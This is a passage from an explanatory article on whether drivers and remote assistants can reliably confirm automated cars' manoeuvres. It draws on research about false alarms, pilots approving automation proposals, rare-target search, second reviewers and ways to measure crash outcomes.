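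In the second experiment, only half of the videos contained a hazard, and 48 other drivers heard some beeps when nothing was wrong. A fifth of the beeps were false for one group and half for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them. On the safe videos, a false beep made participants answer sooner that there was no hazard, so they evidently heard the sound.

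Song and Wolfe also review simulator studies with results more favourable to imperfect warnings. In some, drivers braked sooner with a warning system even though more than 20% of its warnings were false. Several of the studies in which drivers tolerated false alarms had eight or fewer per session, while Song and Wolfe's participants heard at least 20. Their participants also found about 93% of the hazards, which left little room for improvement. Distracted drivers might have benefited more from warnings.

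A confirmation prompt is harder to ignore than a beep because the car stops if nobody answers. Habituation is therefore more likely to make people answer quickly and without thinking than to make them stop answering. The overtaking experiment at Ulm fits this explanation, since participants who had approved twelve manoeuvres on clear roads took hardly any longer to respond when there was an oncoming car. The experiment doesn't prove the explanation, because Walch and colleagues had no group that met the oncoming car first.

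### Pilots who approve flawed proposals

Pilots of modern airliners often work under what researchers call management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and carries it out only after a human agrees. This closely resembles a car asking for approval of a manoeuvre.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents each while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a different problem that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in. The pilots often failed to notice the problem and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

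Some of the problems were in the instruction itself. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other cases the instruction was sensible, but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot did not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at noticing problems of this second kind, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

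Olson gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach, on the assumption that the pilot will want a new descent. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow those limits. Pilots look for the changes they expect, so they often don't notice that the limits are gone.

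Cars can surprise people in the same way. A Tesla driver who presses the accelerator in a turning lane may expect the car to turn, but it drives straight on. A remote assistant who answers a question about a bus may think they are only describing it, but the car drives past because of the answer. In both cases the human could see the road correctly and still approve a dangerous maneuver.

Loading the proposal automatically can make people more likely to miss errors. According to Olson, a 1999 simulator study found that when the automation entered instructions from air traffic control by itself, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in the altitude had apparently made pilots think about it, and choosing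 the sign or colour might do the same for a driver.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer problems both when they had high trust in air traffic control and when they had low trust in the automation. A designer therefore can't assume that making drivers more suspicious of the car will improve their answers.

The pilots had difficulty despite having far more training than ordinary drivers, so a driver's consent may not be a reliable safeguard either. But the pilots had to compare an instruction with the aircraft's state, the flight rules and the likely behaviour of several computers, which is much harder than naming the colour of a light. The aviation results apply best to approvals of a whole manoeuvre, such as overtaking or crossing a solid line, where the human has to imagine what will happen next.

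### Wording, delays and a look at the road

Neutral wording gives the human no guess to copy. A car could ask "What colour is the light?" and offer the same buttons every time, whatever its own guess. In the example, this would bring false gos back down from 113 to 25, but raise false stops from 613 to 1,225. The experiments with flight plans and markers support the idea that suggestions mislead people, but they did not compare two wordings of a question, so they do not show how large the benefit would be.

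Olson and Sarter attribute the problems pilots missed to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A prompt could therefore also state the consequence of each answer, for instance "No active signals: the car will pass the bus". This takes a little longer to read, but the delay matters less once the car has stopped.

Telling people to be careful seems to help little. In the experiment with hazard rates of 1% and 10%, Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half the participants about the low-prevalence effect and told them to look for rare hazards, but the warning made no significant difference. With 16 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but a reminder in the owner's manual is unlikely to do better than one read just before the task.

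Making people wait before they answer has also had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers forced participants to respond more slowly and found no improvement in detecting rare targets. The delayed button in the Ulm overtaking study did not prevent a head-on collision in the simulator. A delay gives people time to look again, but they may just wait for the button to become active.

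Gaze checks can't catch people who look straight at a danger and don't react, as some drivers did on the test track. Olson reports a similar result in a cockpit simulator, where nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error missed it. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. Gaze checks are worth having for mirrors and side roads that drivers often neglect, but passing one is weak evidence that the driver's answer is right.

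### Asking a second person

A second, independent answer changes the balance between errors. Suppose the car goes only if two people both say "go", and each is wrong 12.5% of the time:

| Car's best guess | Rule | False gos | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | One person says "go" | 25 | 1,225 |
| Go | Two people say "go" | 3 | 2,297 |
| Stop | One person says "go" | 1,225 | 25 |
| Stop | Two people say "go" | 153 | 47 |

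For the car that leans towards stopping, the two answers together prevent 153 of its 200 false stops but create 153 false gos. This is still not worthwhile unless a false go is less harmful than a false stop, but it is far better than relying on one person.

The benefit depends on the two people making different mistakes. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, had people search for a T among Ls, showing them each display twice. Most misses were random, so a person who overlooked the T once would not necessarily overlook it again. This suggests asking even the same person twice could help.

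A second check is less promising for hard-to-see targets. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants missed the same target on both viewings almost twice as often as they would have if their errors were random (12.8% compared with 6.8%). The excess came especially from targets that were harder to see, which resemble the objects that cars ask about. If low sun has washed out the lamps in the camera picture, two assistants viewing it may well make the same mistake.

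The two people also have to answer separately. *Individual differences* reports that having two people search together did not improve detection of rare targets. Two assistants sharing one screen might likewise give only a single opinion. A second answer also doubles the work for a remote assistance centre, which is a serious drawback during a surge in requests. Asking two people makes most sense for the few questions where a wrong "go" is especially dangerous, such as whether a school bus has its stop arms out.

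### Test prompts

A company could give its assistants recorded scenes that call for a "stop", so that they see such situations more often. Of the seven changes that Wolfe and other researchers tried in the laboratory, only one helped people find rare targets. Participants did a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback, then returned to trials with rare targets and no feedback. Their false alarms also increased, which in a car would mean more false stops.

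Adding a few test scenes throughout the day would probably not be enough. If 200 of 10,000 real prompts call for a "stop", a company would have to add about 890 test scenes that also call for one to raise the share to 10%, and Kosovicheva and colleagues' participants still missed over a third of the hazards at that rate. Raising the share to half would take 9,600 extra scenes and nearly double the assistants' work. A short burst of test scenes at the start of a shift, or after a long run of "go" answers, would add much less work, but it is uncertain how long the effect would last in this job.

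Drivers are harder to train this way. A car can't safely ask for a pretend decision about a real junction while it is moving, and drivers would soon resent quizzes that served no purpose on their journey. The more practical way to make "stop" a less rare answer is to drop the prompts where "go" is almost certainly right. Tesla partly does this when it lets a car follow another vehicle through a green light. But each dropped prompt removes a chance for the driver to catch a mistake the car has made with high confidence.

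### Measuring crashes with and without prompts

The experiments with videos, letters and cockpits can show why people answer wrongly, but neither they nor the figures that Tesla and Waymo have published can show whether prompts make driving safer overall.

Ordinary warnings have a better record. Song and Wolfe cite studies of police-reported collisions in which cars with forward collision warnings, which alert the driver to an imminent crash, had lower crash rates. An on-road study they cite found that drivers with these warnings responded sooner when they came too close to the vehicle ahead, but also tended to follow other vehicles more closely. These results show that a signal from the car can prevent crashes even if drivers offset part of the benefit by taking more risk. They do not apply directly to prompts, because drivers respond to a warning by braking, while the answer to a prompt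 can send the car forward.

A company could first have its cars record their best guess before asking. Reviewers who had not seen the guess or the answer would then use video and signal records to determine whether the car should have gone. This would fill in all four rows of the error table with data from real prompts. It would not show whether drivers pay less attention because they expect the car to ask. To measure that, the company would have to assign prompts at random to some cars and compare how the two groups drive.

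Such a comparison would need to count more than red-light violations. Suppose that, over 100,000 prompts, one false go in 100 leads to a crash and one false stop in 1,000 leads to a collision from behind. The car that leans towards going would have 20 crashes if it didn't ask and about 15 if it did, 12 of them from false stops. If one false stop in 500 led to a collision, asking would raise the total to 27 crashes, even though violations would still fall by seven-eighths.
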